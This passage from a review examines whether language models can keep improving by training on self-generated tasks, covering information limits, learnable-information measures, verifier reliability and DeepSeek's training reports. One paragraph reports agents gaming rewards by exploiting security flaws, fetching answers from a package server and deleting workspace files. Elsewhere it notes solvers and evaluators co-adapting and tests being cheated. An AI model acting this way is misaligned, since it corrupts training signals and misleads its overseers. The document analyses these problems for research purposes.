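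On this view, a closed loop can only make a model more reliable at what it can already do. Suppose a model finds the right answer to a question in one of 20 attempts. Training might raise that to 15 of 20, which would be very useful, but the model could already produce the answer before training. Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards mostly produces this kind of improvement.

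But the condition matters a great deal. R-Zero's voting loop comes close to meeting it because its labels come from the solver itself, but Absolute Zero doesn't meet it, since the Python interpreter can show that the model's answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues say that outside data or checking against true answers can add information.

### Computation can make old information useful

A better reply than pointing to exceptions is that mutual information doesn't measure how much work it takes to use the information one already has. For example, the number 8,051 fully determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, so being told them adds no information in this sense, but someone who has only the number and needs the factors still has to work them out.

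The rules of a board game determine what good play is, and AlphaZero learned to play at a superhuman level from those rules. The rules count as an outside signal under the theorem, but they are short and never changed during training. A steady inflow of new information therefore can't explain the improvement, most of which came from computation.

The theorem is therefore sound, but it doesn't limit ability in a way that supports the pessimistic argument. A loop can keep improving as long as its rules and stored knowledge have consequences it hasn't yet worked out. In chess, improvement ends with perfect play, but in formal mathematics there will always be harder theorems to prove, because no program can decide for every statement whether a proof exists.

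Many language-model loops lack AlphaZero's two advantages, which were a search that improved on the network's own choices and rules that determined the winner. R-Zero's majority vote is a much less reliable substitute for such rules. Proofs in formal mathematics can be checked reliably, but most true statements are uninteresting, and a loop could prove new ones forever without learning a useful method. The self-guided prover's long strings of "A or B or C" were a small example of this problem.

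### Two meanings of learnable information

A useful measure would show how much a particular learner can still learn from its data, given the learner's size and computing time. Two groups proposed such measures in 2026 under nearly the same name.

Liu and colleagues begin with an observer that has a limited number of parameters and limited time to compute. The observer looks for the model P that gives the shortest total description of the data:

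length of P + average of log(1/P(data)).

The first term is the structure the observer has to learn, and the second is what remains unpredictable to it. Liu and colleagues treat the first as learnable information. Endless copies of one equation score low on both terms. Random digits contain almost no structure and remain unpredictable. Varied problems that share methods score high on the first term, provided the observer is strong enough to find those methods.

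To estimate the first term, they train a model on the data and compare how well it predicts each token before learning from it and after training. If the model first gives a token a probability of 1/8 and later gives it 1/2, its loss on that token falls from 3 bits to 1, so the token adds 2 bits to the total. They argue that progress can last only if this total rises from one round of generated data to the next.

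They tried the measure on Absolute Zero's three kinds of code task. Stronger proposers wrote data with more learnable information, which supports the third premise. Writing a program involved much more of this information than predicting an input or an output. Over several rounds of the loop, however, the measure fluctuated sharply instead of rising. It also rose and then fell as the observing model got larger, which the researchers attribute to larger models memorising the data.

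These were small diagnostic experiments, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is new and little tested. A high score doesn't guarantee progress, because data can have plenty of structure that is useless for any task. Liu and colleagues recommend that a loop keep its proposer and verifier in step with the solver, give the learner more capacity over time and seek out new information. The experiments did not test a system that does all three.

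Wang and colleagues measure something different. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then see how much harder the next round's text is for it to predict:

gain = average cost of the new round − average cost of the old round.

If the small model fits the old round perfectly, this equals the divergence between the two rounds (a measure of how much their mixes of text differ) plus the change in their entropy (a measure of variety). Suppose half the questions in the old round are of kind A, a quarter are of kind B and a quarter are of kind C. A question of kind A then takes 1 bit to encode, and one of kind B or C takes 2.

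| New round | Average cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix | 1.5 bits | 0 |
| Only A | 1 bit | −0.5 |
| Only B | 2 bits | +0.5 |

A round that repeats the old mix has zero gain, as it should. But a round containing only B has a positive gain, even though it adds no new kind of question and drops two old ones. The measure also depends on wording, so an old problem might look new if its story changes.

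Despite these weaknesses, the gain gave a useful warning in practice when Wang and colleagues ran R-Zero for 15 rounds, three times as many as in the R-Diverse experiment. It reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 43.0%. Accuracy then fell to 28.9% by round 15. Over the same period, the share of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 75.4% to 55.6%. This second drop shows that the model lost the ability to solve some problems within eight attempts, rather than merely becoming more consistent at what it could already do.

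Across six methods, the gain fell below a preset threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping each run once the gain had stayed low for two rounds, instead of continuing to round 15, raised average accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%. The theorem doesn't fully explain why accuracy declined after the peak, though. According to the paper's appendix, the main R-Zero run checked answers against the true ones, so it apparently wasn't a closed loop. It still got worse, perhaps because its questions had become too repetitive.

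### Does outside material remove the limit?

A middle view is that generated tasks can keep teaching a model if something outside the loop keeps supplying novelty. Wang and colleagues found some support for this. After stopping their improved loop, they added questions from public mathematics collections, and the average score rose from 53.6 to 55.7. They used only the questions, and the model still wrote and checked its own solutions, so new questions alone were enough to restart progress.

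To choose the questions, they trained one small model on the solver's correct work and another on its mistakes, then favoured questions that looked more like the mistakes. This worked better than adding the same number of questions chosen at random or by difficulty. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that a loop should look for material that addresses its current failures, because a fixed collection becomes routine.

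The possible sources differ in how fast they can provide something new:

- **Documents** are plentiful. SPADE's run probably used less than a sixth of its collection, and a larger one could last far longer. The thousandth physics text may not call for a new skill, however.
- **Users** bring new problems as their work changes, and a more capable model may attract requests that nobody would have given to an earlier one. This source renews itself, but people do much of the renewing.
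- **Physical experiments** can reveal facts that no document contains. They are also slow. A laboratory that ran 100 week-long experiments at a time would finish about 5,200 a year, while DeepSeek reports running millions of simulated workspaces at once.

Outside material gives the learner new information over time instead of a fixed amount. If new material keeps arriving and keeps demanding new skills, progress has no obvious final limit, but the learner can't take in new facts faster than the source provides them. Computation can produce more tasks from each fact, as it produced a great deal from the rules of chess. How many more depends on whether a verifier can distinguish good answers from bad ones.

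### How far can each kind of checking go?

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and ranks sources of feedback by reliability, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's assessment of its own work at the bottom. It reports that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the feedback is more reliable. Subjects with good checkers also tend to have good benchmarks, which may make improvement easier to detect. Still, the pattern fits the loops described earlier, where filtering by running code prevented a collapse.

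| Kind of work | What the verifier can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Every step follows from the rules | Whether the statement means what people intended, and whether it was worth proving |
| Software | The program passes these tests | How it behaves outside the tests, and whether it cheated |
| Reports, advice and creative writing | The text satisfies a rubric or a judge | Whether the rubric or judge recognises good work |

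A verifier has to improve along with the solver, because a test that was safe with a weaker model may not be safe with a stronger one. While training V4.1-Flash on software tasks, DeepSeek frequently saw agents try to collect reward without doing the task. Some exploited recently published security flaws in the underlying system, and others obtained answers from a server that supplied software packages. Agents also damaged their own workspaces, for instance by deleting essential files. DeepSeek restricted network access and other permissions, and counted a crash caused by an agent as a failed attempt.

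Tasks without a single right answer need a different kind of check. *QUEST* (2026) trained agents to search for facts and write reports with citations, using only synthetic tasks built around rubrics, which list what a good answer should contain. It reports that its largest model did best overall among recent open-weight agents on eight benchmarks. Generated tasks can therefore improve agents even when no program can check the answer.

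In their survey of training beyond human supervision, Yang and colleagues warn that such scores remain proxies for what people want. When a task is as hard as an expert can manage, the people judging it may need a model's help to find mistakes. The solver, task generator and evaluator could then adapt to one another while performance by any independent standard stagnates or declines.

Harder tasks make an imperfect judge less reliable, even if its error rate stays the same. Suppose a judge misjudges 10% of good answers and 10% of bad ones.

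| Share of answers that are good | Share of accepted answers that are good |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 8% |

At the limit of the model's ability, where good answers are rare, most of the answers this judge accepts are wrong. A proof checker that almost never errs avoids this problem, which is one reason to expect generated tasks to produce the most progress in formal mathematics. Someone or something still has to choose which theorems to prove. Chen and colleagues treat deciding what is worth evaluating as a separate problem, which better verification would not solve.

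### What DeepSeek reports about its own training

DeepSeek's technical reports describe how one developer uses generated tasks at scale. In December 2025 it listed four kinds of agent task for V3.2.

| Kind of task | Number | Environment | Source of the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | Real search tools | Generated |
| Programming | 24,667 | Real code | Taken from existing material |
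| Data and calculation | 5,908 | Real programming tools | Taken from existing material |
| General tool use | 4,417 | Generated | Generated |

A model wrote the instructions for 64% of these 85,267 tasks, but it both wrote the instructions and built the environment for only 5%. People had already supplied the problem, the solution and the tests for the programming tasks, which DeepSeek made from millions of pairs of bug reports and fixes collected from the code-sharing site GitHub. An agent installed each project, and DeepSeek kept the task only if the known fix removed the bug without breaking anything else.

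For the search tasks, one agent explored an obscure subject and wrote a question, and several others tried to answer it. DeepSeek kept the question only if a checking agent confirmed the intended answer and found all the other answers wrong. This favours questions that the answering agents can't yet answer, but it gives the checking agent a lot of influence over which questions are kept.

Nine months later, DeepSeek trained the later stages of V4.1-Flash without a new algorithm, and it attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" at those stages to larger, more varied and more easily verified sets of generated data and environments. This is DeepSeek's own assessment, but the company has an interest in knowing which of its investments paid off. Performance on several programming benchmarks kept rising as training continued. To extend progress beyond a single run, DeepSeek merged models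 from different runs and resumed training from the merged model, much as each XLand generation began by learning from the previous one.

DeepSeek's newer process for programming tasks uses several agents. The first chooses a starting point in a project and designs a task with tests. A second builds the workspace and removes anything that could reveal the solution. Others attempt the task, and an inspector studies their attempts for errors and opportunities to cheat. If the task fails inspection, another agent repairs it. DeepSeek checks tasks again when it reuses them in later training.

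Task generation still starts with people's work. DeepSeek draws on public code and on sessions in which employees and outside partners used its models, looking especially for cases where the model did badly. It rebuilds the tools and situations from those sessions so that the model can practise with them. This gives the generator new examples of real weaknesses, but it would probably have much less material if people stopped using the model.

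In the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict a huge collection of writing, DeepSeek treats generated text differently. It removes model-written text that adds little information, because such text mostly restates what the collection already contains and may do harm over a long run. The two policies are compatible because a passage that repeats known facts gives the model little to learn, while a task built from the same facts can require the model to search for a solution and give it feedback on the result.

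### Why do developers still buy tasks?

If models could write all the tasks they needed, we might expect developers to stop paying people for them. The prices that Barber and Denain's interviewees described show that developers still valued human work at the time. Mechanize supplies tasks, so its argument against cheap ones is a claim about its own market, but its figures help explain why developers could keep buying tasks even if automation works well.

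Mechanize estimates that the computation for a task costs $480 in one training run, or $2,400 over five. Suppose a human-made task costs $1,000 and a generated one $10. At $480 of computation per task, the generated task is better value if it teaches more than a third as much as the human-made one. At $2,400, it has to teach 71% as much. As developers use more computation on each task, a modest advantage in quality becomes worth paying for. Spending on human-made tasks could therefore grow even while generated tasks improve.

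A developer might also buy tasks to support automation, as examples for a generator to build on or as independent tests of whether generated training worked. It may hire experts in subjects where models can't yet check answers, then move them to another subject once the models can. Total spending would not show any of these changes.

Heavy use of generated tasks is equally weak evidence that the supply is unlimited, because a finite source can be very useful for years. Better evidence would be how much new human material a developer needs for each further gain. If that amount fell towards zero over many generations of models while scores on independent tests kept rising, automation would be replacing the human contribution. If it stayed constant, generated tasks would be making people's work more valuable without removing the need for it.
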